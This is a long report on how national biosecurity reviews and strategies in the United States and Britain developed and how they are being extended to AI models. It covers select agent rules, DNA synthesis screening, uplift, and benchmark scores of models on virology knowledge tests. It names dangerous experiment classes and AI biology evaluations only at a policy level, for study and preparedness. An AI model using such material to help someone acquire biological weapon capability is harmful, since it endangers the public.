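# Biosecurity preparedness reviews and AI: how national biosecurity frameworks have been extended to advanced AI models

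## Biosecurity, preparedness reviews and the AI systems in question

Biosecurity is the protection of biological agents, materials and knowledge against theft, misuse and deliberate release. Most biosecurity rules developed around physical things, such as bacterial samples, the laboratories that hold them, the packages used to ship them and the people with access to them. Since 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, governments have repeatedly reviewed their readiness for biological threats. These reviews have repeatedly covered the same few measures: oversight of dangerous experiments, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance, stocks of vaccines and drugs, and central coordination. Advanced AI models strain these measures because they can explain biological knowledge or propose a new protein without anyone touching a pathogen, and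 governments have had to work out which of the older measures apply to them.

### Biosafety, biosecurity and biodefense

Biosafety covers the practices and containment that prevent accidental exposure or release. In a university laboratory that keeps a culture of the anthrax bacterium, these include the sealed cabinet in which a researcher opens the tube, and her gloves and respirator. Biosecurity covers the measures that stop somebody from taking the culture on purpose, such as the lock on the freezer, the inventory and the background check on everyone who can open the door. Biodefense is much wider, because it is a state's whole effort to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from biological threats, including the vaccine in a government warehouse, the hospital's emergency plan and the crew that would clean a contaminated building.

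Official definitions follow these lines fairly closely. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ties biosafety to "unintentional" exposure and release, and biosecurity to unauthorized access, theft, misuse and intentional release. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the national biodefense strategy from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department, biodefense includes both and covers natural outbreaks as well as accidents and attacks. The boundary between biosafety and biosecurity is unclear in places. A missing tube, for example, may be a clerical error or the first sign of a theft. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) groups both fields under "biological risk management".

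The American definition of biosecurity covers the protection of "information" as well as agents and materials, and the WHO definition adds technology, skills and data. By these definitions, hazardous knowledge inside a computer model is already a biosecurity concern, though that does not necessarily mean any enforceable rule applies to it.

Australia and New Zealand use "biosecurity" in yet another sense, to mean mainly keeping out and managing pests and diseases of plants, animals and people, as in the Australian Department of Agriculture's *The Biosecurity Act 2015* and the New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries' *Purpose of the biosecurity system*.

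### Who reviews preparedness, and why the reviews rarely bind

A preparedness review is an official or commissioned assessment of how ready a country is for biological threats, with recommendations. Five kinds recur.

An independent commission brings together former officials, legislators and scientists. A legislature may create one by statute, as Congress did with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, or private sponsors may assemble one. An academy study is narrower and more technical. A government department, or Congress through a law, asks a national academy of sciences a defined question, and a committee of specialists answers it in a consensus report. In a defense posture review, a defense minister orders the ministry to examine its forces, plans and organization. A national strategy comes from the head of government's office, usually with an implementation plan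 that assigns tasks to departments. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), for example, updated a 2018 strategy.

The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, assessed the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy in February 2020. It found that unclear roles and decision-making, among other weaknesses, put the strategy's success at risk, according to *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*, an article on the homeland-security news site HSToday.

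Few of these documents are binding. A commission or an academy cannot make law or spend public money. An auditor can press a department for an answer but cannot make it comply. Posture reviews and strategies have more authority because the person who orders them also commands the departments concerned, but that authority does not extend outside government, and a successor can replace the document. A private laboratory, a DNA supplier or an AI developer acquires a new duty only when a legislature passes a statute, a regulator issues a rule under one, or a funder writes a condition into a grant.

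A review can still lead to law. In 2010 President Obama ordered a review to rank the most dangerous agents on the federal control list and to consider tighter physical security for them. The review did not bind laboratories, but two years later regulators amended the binding rules to create "Tier 1", a category for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

### Where a state can intervene

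Someone trying to cause harm with biology would need knowledge, materials and equipment, and would probably have to do some research. If the attempt succeeded, the state would have to detect it and respond. Each of these points has its own policy instruments, and their backing varies considerably.

| Point of intervention | Main instruments in the United States | What gives them force |
|---|---|---|
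| Research | Review of risky proposals; ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research | Loss of federal funding |
| Materials | Federal Select Agent Program; screening of synthetic DNA orders | Criminal and civil penalties for select agents; purchasing conditions on federally funded researchers for DNA |
| Equipment | Export controls; certification of suppliers of benchtop synthesizers | Export law; the same purchasing conditions |
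| Knowledge | Classification, review before publication, controlled access to data, safeguards on AI models | Secrecy law for classified work; otherwise mostly funding terms and voluntary practice |
| Detection | Disease surveillance; air sampling | Government programs |
| Response | Vaccines, drugs and diagnostics; emergency plans | Government purchasing and public health powers |

Dangerous gain-of-function research is the American policy category for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. An executive order of May 2025 introduced the category, and the research policy of July 2026 sets the funding rules for it. Synthesis screening means checking both the customer and the sequence before a company makes or ships synthetic DNA or RNA. A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so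 a rule that covered only mail-order companies would not apply to DNA made this way.

The right-hand column is uneven because no general statute backs the instruments. The United States has no single, overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those of the Select Agent Program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Much of the rest relies on conditions attached to federal funding. The July 2026 research policy binds institutions that take federal life-science funds, and those that violate it can lose the funds for up to five years. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to follow it too. The U.S. government notes in the policy that stopping such research nationwide would take further legislation. The screening policy that the White House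 released on November 5, 2026 also works through funding conditions, requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis equipment from certified suppliers.

Knowledge is the hardest point to control, and it is the point that AI models affect. Export controls, the oldest instrument, work by holding goods at a border. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) points out that a model able to design biological sequences is a file that can be sent across any border instantly. Publication review is hard to apply to models for a different reason: an editor can judge what a manuscript reveals, but developers often do not understand well what a model can do when they release it.

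Detection and response matter because prevention sometimes fails, but they can fail too. BioWatch, the federal program that samples city air for signs of an attack, has lost trust because of false alarms, many of them caused by microbes that live naturally in the environment. The usual conclusion is that a state should act at several points at once. More than 50 experts met in Washington in June 2025 at a roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, also helped pay for the event. The experts broadly favored layering safeguards on models, screening in the supply chain, and then monitoring and preparedness. The roundtable recorded expert opinion and did not measure how much each layer adds, but the reasoning is sound enough, because someone who gets past a model's refusals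 still has to obtain DNA and then make something work.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

The strictest American biosecurity rules originated at a time when buying dangerous microbes was mostly legal. In 1995 a microbiologist obtained three vials of plague bacteria after misrepresenting why he wanted them, and a court convicted him of mail and wire fraud for the deception. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of dangerous agents and rules for transferring them. After the anthrax letters, it barred certain people from access in 2001 and made unregistered possession a crime in 2002.

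The program now works as a licensing system. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service oversees those that threaten livestock and crops. The list contains 63 agents and toxins (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025), and officials review it at least every two years. A laboratory that wants to hold any of them must register, and the FBI conducts a security risk assessment of each person who will work with them. Inspectors visit, sometimes unannounced, and the laboratory must promptly report any theft, loss or release.

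In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions, more than a third of them academic. It conducted 196 inspections and denied access to 18 people, and 8,902 individual risk assessments were active. Laboratories filed 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness or to spread outside the laboratory. They reported no thefts and nine losses. In one case the institution recovered the missing item, and the other eight were record-keeping errors.

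Penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach. Regulators can suspend or revoke a registration. Civil penalties run to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, according to CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison, as does transferring one to someone the sender has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered. The maximum is ten years for "restricted persons", who include fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and members of terrorist organizations. None of these offenses requires proof of intent to harm. A separate section makes developing or possessing biological weapons punishable by up to life in prison.

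The program reports no confirmed theft of a select agent from a registered institution since 2003. That is a good record over two decades, though it covers only registered institutions, and nobody knows how many thefts the rules deterred. The program controls only the physical possession of listed agents. Nobody needs a select agent license to store a genetic sequence on a laptop or ask an AI model about virology. A person who built a listed agent from synthetic DNA would commit a crime by possessing it, but inspectors would have no reason to visit.

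### Two kinds of AI system

Two kinds of AI system matter for biosecurity, and they raise different concerns, but policy documents often treat them as one technology.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of tasks, including ones in biology. They can explain a paper, help plan a project or suggest why an experiment failed, in ordinary language and for anyone with an account. The concern is that these models may enable more people to do things that experts already know how to do.

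A biological AI tool is a specialized model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind put the results in an open database that researchers use in developing drugs. Using such output generally takes training, so the worry is that these tools may extend what experts can do, including in ways nobody has tried. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described general-purpose models as lowering barriers and biological tools as raising the ceiling on what can be done.

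This difference matters for policy. Many older frameworks assume that only a few well-resourced institutions have the most dangerous capabilities, and that a government can register and inspect them. That assumption may no longer hold with general-purpose models. Biological tools raise a separate problem, because lists of controlled items work only if the dangerous things are already known.

Both worries rest on a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person performs with an AI model than without it. In a hypothetical example, if 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with a search engine and textbooks, and 30 of a comparable 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model that answers difficult questions correctly may provide no uplift if the beginners could have found the same answers elsewhere. The choice of task matters just as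 much, because a model that helps someone write a better plan may not help them get the experiment to work.

Much of the disagreement about AI and biological risk is about what has so far kept people from carrying out biological attacks. If the main obstacle is a lack of information, a knowledgeable model removes much of it, but a model helps less if the obstacle is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Most attempts at biological attack by groups without state backing failed because acquiring, growing and weaponizing a pathogen is difficult, which gives some support to the view that tacit knowledge is the obstacle. The Congressional Research Service adds that an AI-generated design remains a prediction until someone physically makes and tests it. However, models can now help with troubleshooting, which is part of what a mentor does,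 and some commercial laboratories use robots to run experiments for remote customers. Studies have begun to measure uplift directly, and their results depend heavily on the model and the task.

The two kinds of system are also being combined. A language model can operate a biological design tool for a user and pass the result to an automated laboratory, so testing either model alone may miss what they can do together.

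How a developer releases a model also matters. Some companies keep a model on their own servers and let customers use it over the internet, so they can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix weaknesses after release. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters (the numbers set during training) are publicly available. Scientists value such models because they can examine them, adapt them and use them with confidential data on their own machines. But the developer cannot see how people use the downloaded copies, or recall them if a dangerous ability is discovered later.

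## What national reviews found and recommended, 2003 to 2025

Reviewers who studied biological threats after the 2001 anthrax letters agreed to a surprising degree about what a country should do. Governments fairly quickly created the boards, councils and strategies that reviewers recommended, but they were much slower to provide funding, establish legal duties and keep leaders in place.

### The Fink report and its seven experiments

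Government statements about the anthrax letters pointed to a microbiologist in the United States who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this raised serious concerns about whether scientists could be trusted and whether the agents they kept were secure. Congress tightened access to the agents, but its rules did not cover research results. The National Research Council, which runs studies for the US national academies, assigned that problem to a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink.

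The committee released the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, in October 2003. It found that existing rules might keep laboratory workers and their surroundings physically safe but did not address misuse. No review body, national or international, had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. The committee wanted such a review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", which would:

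- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect
- help an agent evade diagnosis or detection
- help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Experiments on the list would get a closer look, but most could still go ahead. The committee argued that work useful to a terrorist might also be needed for a vaccine, so banning it without careful assessment could weaken the country's defenses. It expected more such cases, because the 2003 federal budget had just added at least $6 billion for biodefense and more research on pathogens would produce more results that someone could misuse. It also thought regulation was too blunt for judgments that depend on the details of each experiment and on specialist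 expertise.

The Fink committee modeled its proposal on the guidelines for genetic engineering that followed a 1975 scientists' conference at Asilomar, California. Those guidelines require any institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for such work to have a biosafety committee, and about 400 committees had registered by 2003. The Fink committee proposed that they also screen research for potential misuse. This avoided the need for new committees, but it gave a security judgment to people whose job was preventing accidents. An experiment that is safe to carry out can still produce results that could be used to cause harm.

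The committee wanted all such experiments reviewed, whoever paid for them, including those at private companies. But the guidelines bound only institutions with federal support, and companies without it followed them voluntarily. The committee acknowledged that its system would not stop a determined individual and that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

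The Bush administration welcomed the proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *National Academy of Sciences Releases Key Report on Biomedical Research*. In 2004 it created the advisory board that the committee had asked for, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board's meeting on June 30, 2005 included the swearing-in of its members and a presentation on the experiments of concern (NSABB, 2005). The board could advise the government but could not approve or stop experiments. Federal funders put a close version of the seven classes into their research policy in 2012, and the seven categories in the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research still overlap heavily with them. The gap for privately funded work also remains.

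### "World at Risk" and the forecast for 2013

The next major review looked at terrorism more broadly. In 2007, Congress created a nine-member commission and gave it 180 days to assess every federal program against the spread and terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction. Former senator Bob Graham was chairman and former senator Jim Talent was vice-chairman. The members and staff interviewed more than 250 officials and experts. The commission concentrated on biological and nuclear weapons, which could kill the most people.

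*World at Risk* (2008), the report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, argued that US nuclear policy tried to secure material before terrorists could get it, while policy on bioterrorism put too little emphasis on prevention. The commission attributed this partly to culture, since everyone in the nuclear industry had worked under strict security since the first nuclear explosion, but biologists had never experienced a comparable event. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, did not change biology in the way that Hiroshima changed the nuclear profession.

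The commission could also point to physical weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had checked perimeter security at the five American laboratories with the highest level of biological containment against 15 criteria. Three did well, but one of the others met only four criteria and the other only three. Both still complied with the federal rules on select agents, so the audit had also found a fault in the rules.

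The first of the commission's 13 recommendations was a package of domestic measures against bioterrorism. It asked for a review of how the country secured dangerous pathogens, a strategy for tracing the source of an attack, tighter oversight of high-containment laboratories, a stronger security culture among biologists and a faster medical response. Other recommendations covered global disease surveillance and the treaty that bans biological weapons. The commission also wanted one senior White House adviser to be responsible for the whole subject, because separate national security and homeland security staffs were both overseeing it.

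The government acted quickly on some of these recommendations. In 2009 President Obama appointed a White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction and merged the two staffs. His 2010 order on select agents, which led to the stricter "Tier 1" rules, covered much of what the commission had wanted from a review of pathogen security. Medical response improved less, and in a January 2010 report card the commissioners gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack.

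But the commission is best known for forecasting that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It also thought they were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the forecast drew more attention and more criticism than the recommendations did.

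No attack of the kind the commissioners had in mind happened. In April 2013 letters containing the toxin ricin reached the mail facilities that serve the White House and the Senate, but nobody died. In August a nerve agent killed hundreds of people near Damascus, but Western governments blamed the Syrian army, which makes it an attack by a state rather than by terrorists. This does not refute the forecast, because "more likely than not" allows for a substantial chance of no attack. The commissioners could also credit the quiet five years to the action they had called for. The forecast was therefore very hard to prove wrong, so it deserves little credit either way.

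I think the more useful question is why attacks have been so rare.

The commissioners reasoned from capability and access. They noted that biotechnology was spreading, many collections of pathogens were poorly guarded, and al Qaeda had declared an interest in such weapons. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose participants put more weight on intent. In their view, most terrorist groups want dramatic attacks that are immediately attributed to them, and a disease outbreak is poorly suited to that. Apocalyptic groups may be more willing to use disease, but they are usually too small to develop a weapon. But the participants found no fully satisfactory explanation for the near absence of biological attacks, so forecasts in either direction warrant caution.

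### The Blueprint for Biodefense

The next influential review, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, was published in October 2015 by the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a privately sponsored group led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge. Ebola cases in Texas and New York a year earlier had shown how unsure American hospitals were about handling the disease. The panel found that many departments were responsible for parts of biodefense, but nobody led the whole effort. The first of its 33 recommendations was to put the vice president in charge, and others included a single national strategy and a unified budget.

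Congress required such a strategy in a defense law of December 2016. The vice president, Mike Pence, did not get the proposed job until February 2020, after the coronavirus had reached the United States, and his role covered only that outbreak. In *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the panel, by then called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, reviewed its own recommendations and found that only a few of the specific actions were complete.

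The commission's second *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) again called for stronger White House leadership. In November 2026 the commission addressed AI more directly, warning that it might design agents that evade existing methods of tracing an attack to its source, and arguing that it could also improve those methods, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

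### Ranking capabilities in synthetic biology

These commissions mostly asked whether the government was ready. The Defense Department put a narrower question to the national academies: which advances in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things and their parts, should worry it most? The academies' committee answered in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) with a method for comparing capabilities. It used four factors:

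- **Usability of the technology:** how easy and cheap a technique is, and how fast it is improving.
- **Usability as a weapon:** whether someone could produce and deliver the result, how many people it might harm and how predictable the effects would be.
- **Requirements of actors:** the expertise, money and facilities that a person or group would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** how well a state could prevent an attack, recognize it, trace it and treat the victims.

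The committee's members compared capabilities by expert judgment, not a numerical score, and had to explain each ranking in terms of these factors. A technique that could cause great harm, but that only a large institute with rare skills could use, would rank high on the second factor and much lower on the third. A new machine that replaced those skills would be a reason to rank the technique higher.

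The committee ranked re-creating known viruses among the greatest concerns. It ranked creating entirely new pathogens much lower, because nobody knew enough biology to design one reliably. It also warned that lists of dangerous agents, the basis of the Select Agent Program, would not be enough to manage the risks of synthetic biology. The committee's method is useful for thinking about AI because it separates effects that people often confuse. The fear that chatbots will lower barriers belongs mainly under the third factor, while the fear that biological tools will raise the ceiling of harm belongs mainly under the first two. The academies took up AI in a separate study in 2025.

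### American strategies and the arrival of AI

In September 2018, the Trump administration published the strategy that Congress had required. It covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats together and made the health secretary head of a steering committee of departments. In February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading, the GAO complained about unclear roles, mainly in this arrangement. The secretary could gather information from other departments, but the departments had no agreed way to decide jointly where money should go.

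The Biden administration's 2022 strategy moved overall direction to the White House and set deadlines, such as developing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Congress did not provide the $88 billion over five years that the administration had requested for pandemic preparedness, but it did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. By March 2026, according to Buchanan and colleagues, the government had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House's central coordinating function.

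After COVID-19 put an aircraft carrier out of action in 2020, the defense secretary ordered a Biodefense Posture Review in 2021. The Pentagon published it in August 2023. The reviewers concluded that biological defense needed clearer priorities and better coordination across the department, so the Pentagon created a Biodefense Council of senior officials to provide both. The council has an advantage over a national steering committee because all its members answer to the same secretary.

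AI became a central subject only with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in the defense law for 2022. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), the commission argued that China was close to overtaking the United States. It recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years, create a national coordination office for biotechnology, and treat biological data as a strategic resource, partly because AI models need the data for training. Biosecurity was one part of a program mainly about industrial and military strength. Congress included several of the commission's defense proposals in its annual defense law of December 2025, but the coordination office needed separate legislation.

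### Britain's two strategies

The UK Government's *2018 UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018), Britain's first cross-government strategy on biosecurity, set out four tasks: understand, prevent, detect and respond. ADS (2023), a British trade body for the aerospace, defense and security industries, says the strategy was partly a response to that year's attack in Salisbury, although the weapon used there was a chemical nerve agent. Three international public health emergencies, COVID-19, Ebola and mpox, followed within five years, according to HS Today's *UK to Launch ‘Biothreats Radar’ While Addressing the Risks of Biotechnology*.

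The June 2023 strategy kept the four tasks and made responsibility for them much clearer. It set 15 outcomes for 2030 and named a lead department for each. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, particularly welcomed the appointment of a lead minister and a senior official to oversee the work, with an outside advisory board to check on it. The Center for Global Development considered the strategy the first to give real thought to implementation, after criticism that nobody had known who was responsible for what during COVID-19. It also noted that the 2018 strategy did not mention AI. The 2023 version discussed AI largely as an industry in which Britain could lead responsibly.

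Labour took office in July 2024, and in October McFadden (2024), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the new government had adopted the strategy. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called the strategy world-leading but found that its first year of implementation had gone more slowly than expected. Officials issued a first progress report in July 2025. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* argued that the real test was whether funding and coordination would match the strategy's ambition.

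The UK Government's second progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), states that fourteen departments and agencies now use the "Biothreats Radar", a shared system for tracking outbreaks, and that officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The government also ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It reports progress on all 15 outcomes and says it is on track to meet its medium-term commitments by 2028.

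That is the government's assessment of itself, but the report gives enough detail for readers to check parts of it. For instance, officials had promised to expand a program for rapid genetic diagnosis of lung infections from 10 hospital trusts to "up to 30", and they reached 18 sites. Synthesis screening remained voluntary, and the government had yet to decide whether to make it a legal duty. It also planned to look at options for legislation on the risks of AI-enabled biology. In August 2026 ministers were considering changing existing law to require screening, according to people familiar with the plans cited in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

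Outside experts disagree about what the strategy can achieve. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* reproduces a passage from Christopher East's 2026 stocktake of the strategy's implementation for the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute. East describes the approach as implicit "deterrence by denial", the idea that an enemy will not bother with an attack that is likely to fail. He also recalls the council's 2023 verdict that the strategy was an important step but needed sustained attention to implementation.

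In *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Al Mauroni admires the strategy but doubts that it will deter anyone. He argues that a group that wants to spread panic does not need many casualties, since the anthrax letters killed five people and caused years of alarm. This seems right for such a group, though a state planning to disable an army might calculate differently. Faster detection would be worthwhile either way, because it would also help against natural outbreaks.

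### Which advice recurs, and how much governments delivered

| Review | Main recommendation | Outcome | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2003 | Review seven classes of experiments before they begin | Advisory board in 2004; similar classes in federal research policy from 2012 | None |
| *World at Risk*, 2008 | Put more effort into preventing bioterrorism | White House coordinator; stricter select agent rules; failing grade for medical response | None |
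| *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, 2015 | Put the vice president in charge, with one strategy and budget | Congress required a strategy; no permanent role for the vice president | Not a focus |
| *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, 2018 | Assess capabilities and look beyond lists of agents | A method for later assessments; the agent list remains | Not a focus |
| US strategy, 2018 | Manage all biological threats together | Steering committee; auditors found unclear roles | Not a focus |
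| UK strategy, 2018 | Coordinate work across government under four tasks | Replaced after COVID-19 | None |
| US strategy, 2022 | Direct biodefense from the White House and respond faster | Most of the requested money never came; coordination later stood down | Not a focus |
| Biodefense Posture Review, 2023 | Set priorities across the Pentagon | Biodefense Council | Not a focus |
| UK strategy, 2023 | Give each of 15 outcomes a lead department | Two public progress reports; screening still voluntary in mid-2026 | Mainly as an opportunity |
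| *National Blueprint for Biodefense*, 2024 | Strengthen White House leadership | White House coordination had weakened by 2026 | A growing concern |
| Emerging biotechnology commission, 2025 | Invest $15 billion and create a coordination office | Several defense proposals became law | Central |

The reviews most often recommend putting someone in charge of biosecurity, because a biological threat may involve hospitals, farms, laboratories, the police and the armed forces, each with its own department and budget. They recommend better disease surveillance and faster access to vaccines and drugs almost as often. Reviews have addressed oversight of research since 2003, while screening of DNA synthesis orders became prominent later, as ordering DNA grew cheaper and easier.

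The GAO's audits suggest that repeating this advice has not been enough. In 2010 the auditors found that the United States had neither a national strategy for disease surveillance nor a leader responsible for one. The White House issued a surveillance strategy in 2012, but in 2020 the auditors found similar problems of authority in the national biodefense strategy. In 2021 they reviewed exercises and real incidents from before COVID-19 and found that agencies had no routine way to examine the results together and correct the underlying causes. In 2022 they added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to their list of high-risk federal activities.

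Mauroni blames part of this on a lack of reporting. He writes that the GAO has repeatedly told agencies how to report on what they planned, what they did and what comes next, yet the US government is "remarkably bad" at producing such reports. Britain has now published two. Publication does not guarantee good results, but it lets outsiders notice gaps, such as the one between 18 sites and 30. A British plan would not transfer easily, because Britain has a centralized health service, whereas American states run much of their own public health.

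Mauroni also has a more basic objection to the American strategies. They group natural disease and deliberate attack together as "biothreats", and he thinks this favors response, since the same hospitals and vaccines are used for both. Stopping an attacker beforehand requires different tools, such as intelligence work and control of materials. The counterargument is that a government may not know for weeks whether an outbreak is natural, and it cannot practically run two separate systems while it finds out. A joint strategy makes sense for detection and treatment, provided someone is also responsible for prevention.

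### Does change require a crisis?

The Graham–Talent commissioners complained of an "all-too-familiar cycle" in which disaster strikes and a commission then explains what the government should have done. Much of the record fits this pattern. The anthrax letters led to the Fink report, the Salisbury poisonings helped bring about Britain's first biosecurity strategy, and COVID-19 preceded Britain's second strategy, the 2022 American strategy and the US biodefense posture review.

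This evidence is weaker than it looks, because crises are so common. Since 2001 the world has had the anthrax letters, SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, major Ebola outbreaks, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. Almost any reform came within a few years of one of them, whether or not the crisis caused it. For example, the 2016 law that required a national biodefense strategy followed Ebola, but it also followed a year of lobbying by the panel that had proposed the strategy.

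Other changes did not follow an outbreak. Congress adopted proposals from the biotechnology commission in 2025 mainly out of concern about China. In October 2026 Britain announced £165 million for a national AI biosecurity initiative (WAM, *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026) in response to a danger that officials expect to grow. So the claim is too strong if it means that governments never act in advance.

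COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but within six years the government had dismantled much of the coordination it had built in response. Buchanan and colleagues describe a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity that has run for nearly 30 years and through six administrations. The select agent rules have lasted much longer than any of the coordinating offices. They rest on federal law, so a new president cannot stop enforcing them just by replacing a strategy.

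## How much AI adds to biological risk

The case for extending biosecurity rules to AI models rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Most people who might want to cause harm with biology lack the knowledge and skill to do it.
2. AI models can supply some of the missing knowledge and skill.
3. Existing controls act mainly on materials and experiments.
4. Some controls must therefore act on the models.

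People dispute every step of the argument that AI adds to biological risk. Researchers have focused on the claim that models supply what attackers lack, and their results depend heavily on whether they test a model alone, a beginner working at a computer, or a beginner working in a laboratory.

### Skill and intent

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, is the usual example of attackers who lacked the skill to carry out a biological attack. It had money, members with scientific training and a clear wish to kill many people. In the early 1990s it tried several times to use biological agents and failed each time.

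Many people already have the relevant skill, and almost none of them attack anyone. A rare exception is the army scientist who, the FBI concluded, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Participants in the 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore put more weight on intent for similar reasons. If willingness is the limiting factor, spreading the skill more widely might change very little.

An attack requires both willingness and skill, so the number of people who have both depends on how common each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if able to. The expected number of such people is 0.05 among 50,000 people with the skill, and five among five million. This assumes that willingness is equally common in both groups. It may well be less common among trained biologists, who spend years around supervisors, colleagues and background checks,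 in which case people who newly gain the skill are more worrying than these figures imply.

### What the models know

Much of the evidence about models' biological knowledge comes from SecureBio, an American nonprofit. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in their safety documents. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones, so lucky guesses are rare.

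Virologists who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models or help from colleagues. They averaged about 22%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and SecureBio found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

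Three other SecureBio tests cover common methods in molecular biology, laboratory work on especially dangerous human pathogens, and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on these as well. It scored 68% on the test of rare knowledge, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. The comparison with experts is a little rough because each expert usually answered only some of the questions.

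SecureBio also combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, a single score for each model. It uses the same method as the general capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. The index has risen clearly over successive generations of models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score lower than older ones from the same company because they refuse more questions, and refusals count against them. A lower score can therefore reflect better safeguards rather than less knowledge of biology.

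These scores establish that models know a great deal of practical biology, but not that a model makes its user more dangerous. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio's work on AI, call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the virology test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Beam's developers ran only the questions without images, so their scores are not directly comparable with SecureBio's scores for the whole test.

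SecureBio has an interest here too, because it licenses its tests to AI developers and wants the government to require independent testing of models that it buys. Three of its four knowledge tests are private, which keeps developers from training on the answers but also means outsiders can't check the questions.

In newer tests, models complete a piece of work instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on biology tasks done on a computer, such as writing the code that runs a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert on the set of tasks. In *BioMysteryBench* (2026), the testing company Vals AI gives models whole investigations of biological data to carry out. On November 5, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 79%.

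A model that can do this kind of work may be useful to people who already know biology. SecureBio's biologists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol meaningfully helped experts with dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to make up for its limited judgment. This assessment was the opinion of a few specialists and had no comparison group, so it does not measure how large the benefit is.

### Beginners at a computer

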